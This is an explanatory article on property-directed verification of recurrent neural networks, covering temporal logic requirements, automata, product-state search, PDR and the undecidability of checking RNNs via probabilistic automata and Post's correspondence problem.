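# Property-directed verification of recurrent neural networks against temporal safety properties

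## Recurrent networks, temporal safety properties and automata

Property-directed verification is a method for checking whether a recurrent neural network (RNN) obeys a written requirement about sequences. An RNN reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state at each step. People use RNNs to classify text, forecast time series and control machines. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. It learns a finite-state model of the network and uses the requirement to guide the learning. It draws on model checking, which automatically searches a system's possible states for one that breaks a specification.

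RNNs are hard to verify because they have an internal state. A feed-forward network maps one input to one output, so a requirement can relate the two directly. The output of an RNN at step 50 may depend on anything it read in the previous 49 steps, so a requirement has to cover infinitely many input sequences. The usual approach is to run the network alongside a finite automaton that tracks the requirement and search for a joint run that violates it. This requires exact definitions of both the network and the automaton.

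### The network as an infinite automaton

Fix an alphabet, meaning a finite set of letters. A letter can be a character, an English word or a markup tag, and a "word" is any finite sequence of letters. Khmelnitsky and colleagues define an RNN over the alphabet by four items:

- k, the dimension of the hidden state, which is the number of real numbers the network carries from one step to the next;
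- h₀, the start state, a vector of k numbers;
- f, the update function, which takes the current hidden state and the next letter and returns the new hidden state;
- g, the output function, which maps a hidden state to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject).

Given a word a₁a₂…aₙ, the network R computes h₁ = f(h₀, a₁), then h₂ = f(h₁, a₂), and so on up to hₙ. It accepts the word if g(hₙ) = 1. The language of R, written L(R), is the set of all words it accepts.

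In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines f and g for the Elman network, the simplest common design. Each letter becomes a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The network stacks this vector onto the current hidden state, multiplies the result by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed activation function to get the new hidden state. A second layer computes a number from the hidden state, and comparing this number with a threshold gives the verdict. In Bollig's spam filter example, the number is the probability that an email is spam, and the user picks the threshold to trade off missed spam against blocked legitimate mail. Designs such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) have a more complicated f but fit the same four-part description.

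Bollig also points out that an RNN can be seen as an automaton whose states are all the vectors of k real numbers, with f as its transition function and g marking the accepting states. It differs from a textbook finite automaton only in having infinitely many states, which can make it more expressive. For example, a network with k = 1 can start at 0, add 1 on each a, subtract 1 on each b, and accept when its state is 0. It then accepts exactly the words with as many a's as b's. No finite automaton can do this, because it would need a separate state for every possible surplus of a's.

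Hardware stores numbers with finite precision, so a deployed network has finitely many states. But 64 hidden numbers of 32 bits each allow up to 2^2048 combinations, far too many to list.

### Classifiers and controllers

So far the network is a classifier, which reads a complete word and gives one verdict. A controller instead produces an output at every step, and its outputs affect what it reads next.

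*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) defines this loop precisely. At each time step the environment is in some state x, for instance the position and speed of a cart. The network receives an observation of x, which may reveal only part of it. From the observation and its hidden state h, the network computes an action and a new hidden state. The environment then moves to a next state that x and the action permit. There may be several, which is how the model represents wind, sensor noise or anything else outside the network's control. A run of the system is therefore a sequence of pairs (x, h).

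Requirements on a controller usually concern the environment, not the hidden state. In Hosseini and colleagues' setting, the basic statements are linear inequalities over x, such as "the cart's position is at most 2". The system satisfies a requirement only if every run from every permitted start does, whatever the environment does. Their definition also allows several networks in one environment and covers LSTMs and state-space models such as Mamba, which also carry a hidden state.

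### Statements about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard language for such requirements. Computer scientists first used it to specify concurrent programs. An LTL formula makes a statement about a single run, and its truth can change from one position of the run to the next. On top of "and", "or" and "not" it has four main operators, here with one step standing for one day:

- Next (X): "Tomorrow the shop is closed."
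- Always (G): "From today on, the front door is locked every day."
- Eventually (F): "The parcel arrives today or on some later day."
- Until (U): "The patient stays in bed until the fever breaks, and the fever does break."

"φ until ψ" holds at position i exactly when ψ holds at some position j at or after i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j. The other two operators reduce to "until", since "eventually ψ" is "true until ψ" and "always φ" is "not eventually not φ".

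Pnueli's original logic describes infinite runs, whereas a classifier reads finite words. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, worked out what the same formulas mean on finite runs, a variant called LTLf. "Next φ" is false at the last position whatever φ is, because there is no next position. On an infinite run, "always eventually φ" requires φ to recur forever, but on a finite run it requires only that φ hold at the last position, as does "eventually always φ". Copying a formula from an infinite-run specification into a test for a classifier may therefore produce a much weaker check than intended. The pattern "always, if ψ then eventually φ" does keep a useful meaning on finite runs, and the XML example below relies on it.

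### Safety properties and bad prefixes

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define this precisely using bad prefixes. A finite word is a bad prefix for a requirement if every infinite continuation of it breaks the requirement. A requirement is a safety property if every infinite word that breaks it has a bad prefix.

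*An introduction to model checking* uses a lift as its example. The requirement that the lift never leaves the range of legal floors is a safety property. If a run violates it, there is a first step at which the lift is out of range, and the run up to that step is a bad prefix. The requirement that every request is eventually served is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. No finite run can show that this property is violated, because the lift may still come however long a passenger has waited.

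To refute a general LTL requirement on a finite-state system, a model checker looks for a path into a cycle that the system can repeat forever. To refute a safety property, it only needs a finite path from the start to a bad state, which is also easier for an engineer to read as an error report.

A formula can sometimes be recognized as a safety property from its form. Kupferman and Vardi cite Sistla's result that a formula is safe if it negates only basic statements and has no temporal operators besides "always" and "next". Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is a safety property is PSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm can do it in a reasonable amount of memory but may need exponential time.

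The distinction matters much less for classifiers. A classifier reads only finite words, so every wrong verdict shows up on a finite word, even when the requirement contains an "eventually". The bad event to rule out is the network accepting a word that the requirement forbids. In that sense, any requirement that a finite automaton can express becomes a safety property of the network and the automaton taken together.

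### From a requirement to a finite automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and letter. It accepts a word if the word leads from the start state to an accepting state.

In XML, a text format, a tag such as `<author>` opens an element and `</author>` closes it. Suppose, for example, that every opening tag must eventually be followed by a closing tag of the same name. An automaton that checks this for the author tag alone needs only two states, "settled" and "pending". It starts in "settled", the only accepting state. The letter `<author>` moves it to "pending", `</author>` moves it to "settled", and all other letters leave the state unchanged.

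With n tag names, the DFA's state must record which names are pending, so there are 2^n states. No smaller DFA works, because for any two different sets of pending tags, some string of closing tags closes every tag in one set but leaves a tag pending in the other. Ten tag names require 1,024 states.

Few people write such automata by hand. In LTLf, the author requirement is "always, if `<author>` then eventually `</author>`". As a regular expression, it is x\* + (o + c + x)\* c x\*, where o is the opening tag, c is the closing tag and x is any other letter. This means the document either contains only other letters or consists of any sequence of letters, then a closing tag, then only other letters.

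Regular expressions describe exactly the regular languages, which are the languages that DFAs accept. De Giacomo and Vardi show that LTLf can express only some of these languages. For example, LTLf cannot express that a word has even length.

Both notations compile into DFAs, but the increase in size differs. A regular expression first becomes a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for one letter and accepts a word if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. This automaton stays small. *From Finite Automata to Regular Expressions and Back* (Gruber and Holzer, 2014), a survey, reports that an expression with n occurrences of letters needs at most 22n/5 states and transitions in total, if the automaton may also make moves that read no letter. Making the automaton deterministic can increase its size exponentially. Each state of the DFA stands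 for a set of states that the nondeterministic automaton could be in, so m states can become as many as 2^m. For example, checking that the tenth letter from the end is an "a" takes 11 states in a nondeterministic automaton and 1,024 in a DFA.

De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, describe the standard way to convert an LTLf formula into a DFA. The first step translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton of up to exponential size. Determinizing that automaton can add a second exponential, so the DFA for a formula of length n can have on the order of 2^(2^n) states.

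Safety properties can still require very large automata. Kupferman and Vardi prove that an automaton for all the bad prefixes of a safety formula of length n may need 2^(2^Ω(√n)) states, and that 2^(2^O(n)) states suffice. The lower bound holds even for nondeterministic automata.

The idea behind it is easiest to see in a simpler language that they also discuss. Each word has many blocks of n bits, then a marker, then one last block that must match one of the earlier blocks. A formula whose length grows with n² can express this requirement. But a DFA needs a different state at the marker for every possible set of earlier blocks. There are 2^n possible blocks and so 2^(2^n) possible sets, which is more than four billion for n = 5.

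Some of these worst cases can be avoided. Kupferman and Vardi show that, for a system that runs forever, the automaton only needs to recognise at least one bad prefix of each bad run. They call such an automaton "fine". For the safety formulas that people naturally write, a fine automaton is nondeterministic and only exponential in size. A classifier cannot use this shortcut as freely, because it judges each finite word separately and the automaton has to be right about all of them.

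Translating a requirement to a DFA also avoids one exponential blowup if the requirement refers only to the past, as *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows. The XML requirement has a natural past form, evaluated at the end of the document: no opening tag has occurred without a closing tag since. This helps only if the requirement is written in past form directly, because translating between future and past forms itself takes a lot of computation.

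Recent experiments suggest that the worst case is uncommon. In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) computed control strategies from sets of LTLf formulas, with benchmarks based on an annual competition. Their method for objectives that must be guaranteed in advance starts by building a DFA for every formula, yet it solved a large fraction of the instances within the time limit. The benchmarks come from controller design, so the result may not carry over to neural networks. However, requirements on networks in this literature tend to be short, and for short formulas the automaton is rarely the bottleneck.

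### What it means for a network to satisfy a requirement

Let A be the DFA for the requirement and L(A) the set of words it allows. One could demand that the network accept exactly these words, L(R) = L(A). Khmelnitsky and colleagues reject this reading as too narrow, because it would force the network's language to be regular, which it rarely is in practice. They use inclusion instead:

L(R) ⊆ L(A)

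The property automaton A must accept every word that the network R accepts. A counterexample is a false positive, a word that R accepts and A rejects. The same definition applies to controllers if L(R) is the set of runs that the controlled system can produce. The whole system then meets its specification if A accepts all of these runs.

Inclusion makes it possible to test a network against a regular requirement even when the network's real task is not regular. To recognise valid XML, for example, a recogniser has to count, as the a-and-b network did, because elements can nest to any depth and each opening tag needs its own closing tag. The tag automaton only tracks whether a tag name is pending, without counting, but every valid document passes its test. A network that accepts a word that fails the test has therefore made a mistake.

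The journal version of the work, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, gives two words that show how far the test reaches:

- `<book><author></author><author></book>` breaks the requirement, because no closing tag follows the second `<author>`. If the network accepts this word, the check can expose the error.
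- `<book><author><author></author></book>` meets the requirement, because a `</author>` does come after both opening tags. It is not valid XML, since one closing tag is missing, but a network that accepts it still passes.

The check can therefore find only errors that the requirement rules out. Even a network that rejects every word satisfies every requirement of this form, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Finding wrongful rejections requires a second check in the opposite direction.

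To check that the network R accepts every word it must accept, let P be a DFA for those words. The goal is then to show L(P) ⊆ L(R), but the algorithm expects the network on the left. This inclusion holds exactly when the complement of L(R) is included in the complement of L(P). The user therefore swaps the accepting and non-accepting states of P, swaps the network's outputs 0 and 1, and runs the same algorithm. A counterexample is now a false negative, meaning a word that P requires the original network to accept but that the network rejects.

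Making an automaton deterministic can add states, but the resulting DFA can then be complemented without adding more, by swapping its accepting and non-accepting states. This doesn't generally work for a nondeterministic automaton, because a single word can have both an accepting and a non-accepting run, in which case the automaton accepts it both before and after the swap.

For XML, P could describe the valid documents whose elements nest at most three deep. With a fixed set of tags, this language is regular because an automaton can keep up to three open tags in its state. The two checks then bound the non-regular language of all valid documents from both sides, since the network must accept everything in L(P) and nothing outside L(A). Neither check constrains the network on documents in L(A) but outside L(P), which include the more deeply nested documents and those with miscounted tags.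 A larger depth limit narrows this gap on one side but requires a bigger automaton.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues use the same reversal to test robustness. In this test, P contains every word within a fixed distance of words the network already accepts, for instance all variants of known spam messages with one word replaced. For common distances, such as the number of differing letters or single-letter edits, this neighbourhood of a regular set is also regular. A false negative is then a slightly changed message that the network classifies differently from the original.

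## The combined state space of network and property automaton

To check whether L(R) ⊆ L(A), one can run the network R and the property automaton A in step on the same word and look for a point where R accepts and A does not. The states of this combined machine, called the product, are pairs (h, q), where h is a hidden state of R and q is a state of A.

### Building the product

Write q₀ for the automaton's start state and δ for its transition function. Three definitions fix the product:

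- The start pair is (h₀, q₀).
- On letter a, the pair (h, q) moves to (f(h, a), δ(q, a)).
- A pair (h, q) is bad if g(h) = 1 and q is not an accepting state.

R and A read the same letters, but neither affects the other's state. After any word w, the product is therefore in the pair of the hidden state that R reaches on w and the state that A reaches on w. This follows by induction on the length of w, because the product starts in the pair of initial states and each letter updates each component by its own rule.

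Inclusion therefore fails exactly when some word leads from the start pair to a bad pair. A word does so exactly when R accepts it and A rejects it, which makes it a counterexample.

Any requirement that a DFA can express thus becomes a reachability question, so a single search procedure can check all such requirements. Hardware model checkers use the same reduction. *Incremental Construction of Inductive Clauses for Indubitable Correctness*, a simplified description of a hardware-checking algorithm, notes that automata-theoretic methods reduce every safety property to checking that one condition holds in all reachable states.

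We can check other questions by changing which pairs count as bad. If P is an automaton that accepts words the network must also accept, we can look for false negatives by counting a pair as bad when g(h) = 0 and P's state is accepting. This has the same effect as complementing P and swapping the network's outputs. To test whether the network and P accept exactly the same words, we count a pair as bad when one accepts and the other rejects.

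The definition of a bad pair relies on A being deterministic, because a nondeterministic automaton can have a non-accepting run on a word it accepts. Given an automaton B for the forbidden words, one can use B instead of A, even if B is nondeterministic. A pair is then bad if R accepts and B's state is accepting, since one accepting run of B shows that the word is forbidden. This avoids the exponential growth that making B deterministic can cause.

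### The product for a controller

When the network is a controller, the combined state also includes the state of the environment. Hosseini and colleagues combine environment and network into one joint step from (x, h) to (x′, h′), where x is the environment state and h is the network's hidden state. Adding a property automaton with state q gives combined states (x, h, q).

The automaton reads a label of x that records which of the requirement's basic statements are true at x, because x is a vector of real numbers and a DFA needs a finite alphabet. Two statements, such as "the position is at most 2" and "the speed is at most 1", give four possible labels, and n statements give up to 2^n. A step leads from (x, h, q) to (x′, h′, δ(q, label of x′)). In a start triple, the automaton has already read the label of the initial environment state.

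Suppose a cart must never be beyond position 2 for three steps in a row. The automaton counts consecutive steps beyond position 2. The count resets to 0 if the cart comes back before the third step, and stays at 3 once it reaches 3. A triple is bad if its count is 3. This definition has no output function g because a controller outputs no verdict, and it is the run that violates the requirement.

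A classifier's pair has one successor per letter, while a controller's triple has one per reaction of the environment. If a gust of wind can take any value in an interval, there are infinitely many successors. A search that handles one triple at a time cannot cover them all, so methods for controllers compute with sets of states. Hosseini and colleagues do this by constraint solving. They rewrite a formula about a bounded number of steps as a combination of statements about single steps, instead of building a property automaton.

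*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that RNN controllers are common in partially observable tasks, but that most RNN verification methods target robustness, meaning that outputs stay stable under bounded input changes over a fixed number of steps. The product of network and automaton also covers a fixed horizon of T steps. The automaton counts the steps and, after step T, enters an accepting state that it never leaves, so no search has to go deeper than T.

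### A network with one unit

A small classifier illustrates the search. Its alphabet is {a, b}, and its hidden state is a single number h, which starts at 0. Reading a changes h to max(0, h + 1), and reading b changes it to max(0, h − 1). The network accepts when h is at most 2. It is an Elman network with one unit and the activation function max(0, z), called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

Property 1 is that no accepted word contains aaa. Its DFA has four states. States 0, 1 and 2 record how many a's the word currently ends in, and all three are accepting. State 3 means that aaa has occurred, and it is rejecting and permanent. A bad pair therefore has h ≤ 2 and q = 3. One such pair is reachable:

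| Word so far | h | q | Network | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | accepts | accepts |
| a | 1 | 1 | accepts | accepts |
| aa | 2 | 2 | accepts | accepts |
| aaa | 3 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| aaab | 2 | 3 | accepts | rejects |

The network classifies aaa correctly, but only by coincidence. It stores a running surplus of a's, so a single b after aaa brings the surplus back under the threshold, whereas the automaton's state still records that aaa has occurred.

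The run can also leave the bad pair, whereas a bad prefix stays bad whatever follows. One more a leads to (3, 3), where both machines reject, and another b leads back to (2, 3). A search on a classifier must therefore test each pair as it is reached, not only at the end of a long run.

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Breadth-first search tries all words of length 1, then all words of length 2, and so on. It keeps a queue of pairs whose successors it has not yet computed and a list of all pairs it has seen. If a successor is already on the list, the search drops it, because everything reachable from that pair is reachable from the earlier copy. On Property 1 it finds these new pairs:

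- length 0: (0, 0)
- length 1: (1, 1)
- length 2: (2, 2)
- length 3: (3, 3) and (1, 0)
- length 4: (4, 3) and (2, 3), which is bad

The search stops after seven pairs. For each pair, it stores the previous pair and the letter read to get there, and it follows these links back from (2, 3) to recover the counterexample aaab. The search finishes each length before starting the next, so it would have found any shorter counterexample first.

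Depth-first search follows one run as far as it goes and backs up only when it finds nothing new. On a finite system it also finds a bad pair if there is one, although the run may be much longer than necessary. On this network it can run forever without finding the error. If it always tries a first, it goes through (3, 3), (4, 3), (5, 3) and so on, and never tries the b that would reveal the error. If it tries b first, it settles into the word aabaabaab…, which never contains aaa and raises h by one with every block. It then meets a new pair at least once per block, so it never backs up.

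Iterative deepening fixes this by running depth-first search with a depth limit of 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. It finds aaab at limit 4. Each search repeats the work of the previous ones, but it stores only the current run, whereas breadth-first search stores its whole queue.

None of these searches needs the whole product in advance. The program keeps f and δ as functions and computes a pair's successors only when it reaches that pair. This is the only option for an infinite product, and it saves work on finite ones too. The DFA for ten XML tags has 1,024 states, but a search over words of up to three letters can reach only states with at most three pending tags, of which there are 176, and the program can create them as it reaches them.

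The search can also skip any pair in which q is an accepting state that the automaton never leaves, because no continuation can then break the requirement, whatever h is.

The main difficulty is the number of words, which grows exponentially with length. With an alphabet of 20 letters, there are about 10 trillion words of length 10. The counter network avoids this growth because many words lead to the same pair. Within d letters, h is at most d, so there are at most 4(d + 1) pairs for Property 1, compared with 2^d words of length d alone. In a trained network with dozens of real-valued units, two different words are unlikely to produce exactly the same vector, so the list of seen pairs rules out few words and the search has to go through nearly all of them.

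### Why the search may never end

Property 2 is that an accepted word without b has at most two letters. The network satisfies it because a word of n a's gives h = n, and the network accepts only when h is at most 2. The DFA has five states. States 0, 1 and 2 count the a's before any b, state 3 means three or more a's and no b, and state S means that a b has occurred. Only state 3 is rejecting, and the automaton never leaves S.

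Breadth-first search now finds two new pairs at every length:

| Length | New pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1), (0, S) |
| 2 | (2, 2), (1, S) |
| 3 | (3, 3), (2, S) |
| 4 | (4, 3), (3, S) |
| d, for d above 4 | (d, 3), (d − 1, S) |

No pair in the table is bad, but the table is infinite. After 1,000 letters, the search has visited 2,001 pairs and ruled out counterexamples of up to 1,000 letters, but not longer ones. Dropping the pairs with S, as the automaton allows, halves the work, but (d, 3) still yields a new pair at every length. A person can see from the pattern that h is at least 3 whenever q is 3, and a proof for runs of any length needs this kind of invariant.

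On a finite system, the same search would always determine whether the requirement holds. If the network has N states and the automaton has m, there are at most N·m pairs. The search expands each pair at most once, so it terminates. By then it has visited every reachable pair, and if none was bad, the requirement holds for words of every length. A shortest counterexample has at most N·m − 1 letters, because a run that visited a pair twice could be shortened by cutting out the loop. For an "eventually" requirement on a controller that runs forever, the search has to look for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state.

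Some RNNs have finitely many hidden states by design. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (Svete and Cotterell, 2023) studies Elman networks whose units output only 0 or 1. Such a network with D units has at most 2^D hidden states. For D = 20 that is about a million, few enough for exhaustive search to be realistic.

Every deployed RNN also has finitely many states because it uses finite-precision arithmetic. In standard 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. The counter's h therefore stops growing at that value, and the search for Property 2 ends after about 34 million pairs, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. But the verdict can depend on the number format. If h were an 8-bit whole number that wraps from 255 back to 0, the network would accept a word of 256 a's, and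 Property 2 would be false. A proof about real numbers therefore doesn't automatically apply to the deployed program. Realistic networks also have far too many states for exhaustive search.

### Writing the automaton as recurrent units

The product so far combines an RNN with a DFA. It can also be written as a single RNN, because any DFA can be converted into recurrent units. This construction goes back to Minsky in 1954, and Svete and Cotterell describe it in full.

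There is one unit for each combination of an automaton state and a letter. At any time, one unit has the value 1 and all others have the value 0. The active unit stands for the current state and the letter that led to it. (For the start state, any letter will do.) When the next letter arrives, the unit for state q′ and letter y computes a sum of three numbers:

- 1 if the automaton moves from its current state to q′ on y, and otherwise 0;
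- 1 if the new letter is y and some transition on y leads to q′, and otherwise 0;
- a constant −1.

The sum is 1 only if both conditions hold, and because the automaton is deterministic, they hold for exactly one unit. Every other sum is 0 or −1. ReLU turns −1 into 0 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so an ordinary ReLU layer outputs 1 for that unit and 0 for the rest.

The DFA for Property 1 has four states and two letters, so it becomes eight units. Suppose it is in state 2 and reads an a. State 2 has transitions to state 3 on a and to state 0 on b, so the recurrent weights add 1 to the units (3, a) and (0, b). The input a adds 1 to (1, a), (2, a) and (3, a), because a-transitions enter states 1, 2 and 3. After 1 is subtracted from every unit, only (3, a) is above 0, with a value of 1, which means the automaton has moved to state 3.

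These eight units and the counter's single unit together form a nine-unit RNN. Let s be the sum of the two units that represent state 3, which is 1 if aaa has occurred and 0 otherwise. The pair is bad exactly when 3s − h ≥ 1. If s = 1, the inequality holds exactly when h is at most 2. If s = 0, it cannot hold because h is never negative. One linear output with a threshold therefore detects the bad pairs, and the original network violates Property 1 exactly when the nine-unit network accepts some word.

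Any tool that can check whether an RNN's output ever crosses a threshold can therefore also check regular requirements, without automaton code of its own. The theory also gets simpler, because checking inclusion in a regular language reduces to checking whether a single RNN accepts any word, although no algorithm can decide this for every RNN.

The drawback is a larger network. Minsky's construction uses one unit for each pair of state and letter. The XML requirement with ten tags has 1,024 states and at least 20 letters, so it needs more than 20,000 units. Svete and Cotterell cite a 1995 result by Indyk that |Σ|·√|Q| units suffice, up to a constant factor, for any DFA with |Q| states and |Σ| letters, and that some DFAs need that many.

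Some automata can be encoded with far fewer units than the general construction uses. The XML requirement needs only one on/off unit per tag name, which an opening tag switches on and a closing tag switches off, so ten units replace the 1,024 states. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) points to an exponential reduction in size for bounded Dyck languages, which consist of properly matched brackets nested up to a fixed depth, as in valid XML with limited nesting. It is therefore worth checking a requirement's structure before applying the general construction.

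The engineer adds the automaton's units by hand and leaves the trained weights as they are. The construction therefore doesn't require the network to learn such one-unit-per-state mechanisms, which Svete and Cotterell warn that trained networks are unlikely to develop on their own.

### Two meanings of "property-directed"

Hardware engineers use a similar name, property directed reachability (PDR), for a different algorithm. Aaron Bradley published it in 2010 with an implementation called IC3. Een, Mishchenko and Brayton named it PDR in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability* to link it to Bradley's earlier work on property-directed invariant generation.

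PDR checks finite-state machines whose states are assignments of true or false to a set of variables. It keeps a list of frames, where frame k is a set containing every state reachable in at most k steps, and usually others. When the last frame contains a bad state, PDR uses a logic solver to check whether any state in the previous frame can reach it in one step. If so, that state becomes the next target, and PDR continues working back towards the start. If not, PDR removes the bad state from the frame, along with as many similar states as it can rule out with it. The algorithm ends with a counterexample if the chain of targets reaches a start state. It also ends if two neighbouring frames become equal. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) explains that the common frame is then an inductive invariant, which other software can check independently.

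Searching backwards from the bad pairs can terminate when searching forwards does not. In Property 2, a bad pair has q = 3 and h ≤ 2. The pair before it must have h ≤ 1 and q = 2 or 3, and a pair with q = 2 and h ≤ 1 can only come from q = 1 and h = 0. No pair leads to q = 1 and h = 0, because the first a already raises h to 1. The backward search therefore ends after a few steps without reaching the start pair, while the forward search runs forever. But a backward search must compute all predecessors of a set of states. This is easy for one unit and much harder for a large trained network, where the predecessors can form very many separate regions.

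PDR's guarantee of termination also depends on the state space being finite. Een and colleagues argue that each new fact removes at least one more state from some frame, so PDR must eventually stop. They add that the resulting bound on the number of steps is enormous and doesn't explain why PDR is fast in practice.

For property-directed verification of RNNs, Khmelnitsky and colleagues drew on black-box checking, which combines model checking with testing for systems whose inner workings are unknown. Their algorithm needs no formula for f and no predecessor states, because it only tests whether the network accepts whole words. It learns a small automaton from the results and searches the finite product of that automaton with A. "Property-directed" here means that the property guides the learning from the first automaton onwards. A counterexample from this method is as certain as one from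 PDR, because the algorithm checks the word on the network itself. A "satisfied" result is weaker than PDR's proof, because it relies on random samples.

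## What can and cannot be decided in theory

A search through the pairs of hidden state and automaton state finds a counterexample if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. The problem is undecidable for RNNs in general, so every algorithm for it gives a wrong answer or no answer on some inputs. Even the question of whether a network accepts any word at all is undecidable.

Bollig proves this for Elman networks with ReLU units and rational weights. The proof shows that RNNs can simulate probabilistic automata, which can encode an undecidable tile puzzle.

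### Probabilistic finite automata

A probabilistic finite automaton, a model introduced by Rabin, has n states, with one start state and a set of final states. For each state and letter, it has a probability for every next state, and these probabilities add up to 1. After reading a word, the automaton is in each state with some probability. The value of the word is the total probability of the final states, and the automaton accepts the word if this value reaches a chosen threshold. A DFA is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

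Bollig's example has two letters, here called a and b, and two states. State 1 is both the start state and the only final state. From either state, the letter a leads to state 1 with probability 1/3 and to state 2 with probability 2/3. The letter b swaps the two states. The word a therefore has value 1/3, ab has 2/3, and abb has 1/3. With a threshold of 1/2, the automaton accepts a word containing an a exactly when an odd number of b's follows the last a. It accepts a word without an a exactly when the number of b's is even.

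A DFA could recognise this language, because only four different values occur. In general, a probabilistic automaton can produce infinitely many values, and it can then accept languages that no DFA accepts.

### How a ReLU network simulates one

The network's hidden state can hold the list of probabilities, since each new probability is a weighted sum of the old ones. But the automaton's weights depend on the letter it reads, while an Elman network multiplies its hidden state by the same matrix at every step.

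The construction that turns a DFA into recurrent units solves this too, because it has a separate unit for each pair of a state and the letter last read. The example needs four: 1a, 2a, 1b and 2b. The only change is that a unit now receives a probability from the previous states instead of a 0 or 1. This inflow is the probability of moving to the unit's state if the next letter is the unit's own letter. If the next letter is in fact that letter, the unit keeps the inflow as its value. Otherwise its sum is the inflow minus 1, which is never positive, so ReLU sets it to 0. On the word ab the units take these values:

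| Unit | Start | Inflow | After a | Inflow | After ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2a | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The output layer adds the two units for state 1 and subtracts the threshold. Here the result is 2/3 − 1/2, which is positive, so the network accepts. Bollig then applies a sigmoid function, which doesn't change the verdict because its output is at least 1/2 exactly when its input is at least 0.

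### Post's correspondence problem

Post's correspondence problem is a puzzle about tiles that each have a string of 0s and 1s on the top half and another on the bottom half. Each tile can be used any number of times. The problem is to decide whether some non-empty row of tiles has the same string along the top as along the bottom. No algorithm can do this for every set of tiles.

For example, suppose tile x has 1 on top and 110 below, and tile y has 101 on top and 1 below. The row xy is a solution because its top and bottom are both 1101. The row yx is not, because its top is 1011 and its bottom is 1110.

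To compare the strings, Bollig reads each one backwards as a binary fraction. The string 1101 becomes 0.1011 in binary, which is 11/16. Reading backwards makes each new bit the first digit after the point, so if p is the fraction so far, a new 0 changes it to p/2 and a new 1 changes it to 1/2 + p/2.

A probabilistic automaton with two states can do this. It starts in state 1, and p is its probability of being in state 2, the final state. If it reads a 0 in state 2, it moves to state 1 with probability 1/2. If it reads a 1 in state 1, it moves to state 2 with probability 1/2. Otherwise it stays where it is. It can also read a whole tile as one letter, whose matrix is the product of the matrices for the tile's bits, in order.

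Different strings could still give the same fraction. For example, 1 and 01 become 0.1 and 0.10, which are equal. Bollig avoids this by requiring every string on a tile to start with 1. Replacing each 0 with 10 and each 1 with 11 puts any tile set in this form without changing its solutions.

One automaton now computes the fraction p₁ for the top row, and another computes p₂ for the bottom row. A third automaton combines them. On the first letter it tosses a fair coin and from then on behaves either like the top automaton or like the bottom one with final and non-final states swapped. Its value is

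p = ½(p₁ + 1 − p₂),

which equals 1/2 exactly when the two rows match.

An acceptance threshold tests for "at least" rather than "exactly", so one more step is necessary. Run two independent copies of the combined automaton, and accept if the first ends in a final state and the second does not. The probability of this is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4 and reaches 1/4 only at p = 1/2. For the two tiles above:

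| Row | p₁ (top) | p₂ (bottom) | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/2 | 3/8 | 9/16 | 63/256 |
| xy | 11/16 | 11/16 | 1/2 | 64/256 |

With the threshold at 1/4, the automaton rejects x by a margin of 1/256 and accepts xy. The corresponding RNN accepts exactly the rows of tiles that solve the puzzle. An algorithm that decided whether an RNN accepts at least one word would solve Post's problem, so no such algorithm exists. Bollig's result also covers networks that accept only when the output is strictly above the threshold, though the proof for that case requires a more detailed analysis of the transition probabilities.

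The combined automaton in this proof has five states, so two copies have 25 joint states, and the network has 25 units per tile. Post's problem is undecidable even for some fixed number of tiles, so emptiness is undecidable even for RNNs of one fixed size, where only the weights differ between instances.

### What follows for checking requirements

"The network accepts nothing" is a regular requirement. Its DFA A has a single state, which is rejecting, so L(A) is empty and L(R) ⊆ L(A) holds exactly when L(R) is empty. A general algorithm for checking regular requirements would therefore decide whether L(R) is empty, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

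More ordinary requirements are no easier to decide. Property 1 from the counter example was that no accepted word contains aaa. One can encode the tile puzzle in it by spelling each tile as a block of a's and b's and adding a few states that delay the comparison of tiles until the network has read aaa. The resulting network accepts only words that contain aaa, and it accepts at least one word exactly when the tiles have a solution. Some requirements can be decided, such as one that forbids only finitely many words, since one can run the network on each forbidden word.

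If a network violates the requirement, checking all words in order of length will eventually find a counterexample, because exact arithmetic on rational weights can determine whether a given word is one. Confirming that no counterexample exists is harder. Any tool that never gives a false verdict must run forever or stop without an answer on some networks that satisfy their requirement.

This is a worst-case statement, so it does not establish how often a tool fails on networks that people train in practice. The one-unit counter satisfies Property 2, and a short backward search proves it even though the forward search never ends.

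### The older route through Turing machines

Bollig also mentions Siegelmann and Sontag's earlier and better-known result that RNNs can simulate every Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and no algorithm can decide whether a given one ever halts.

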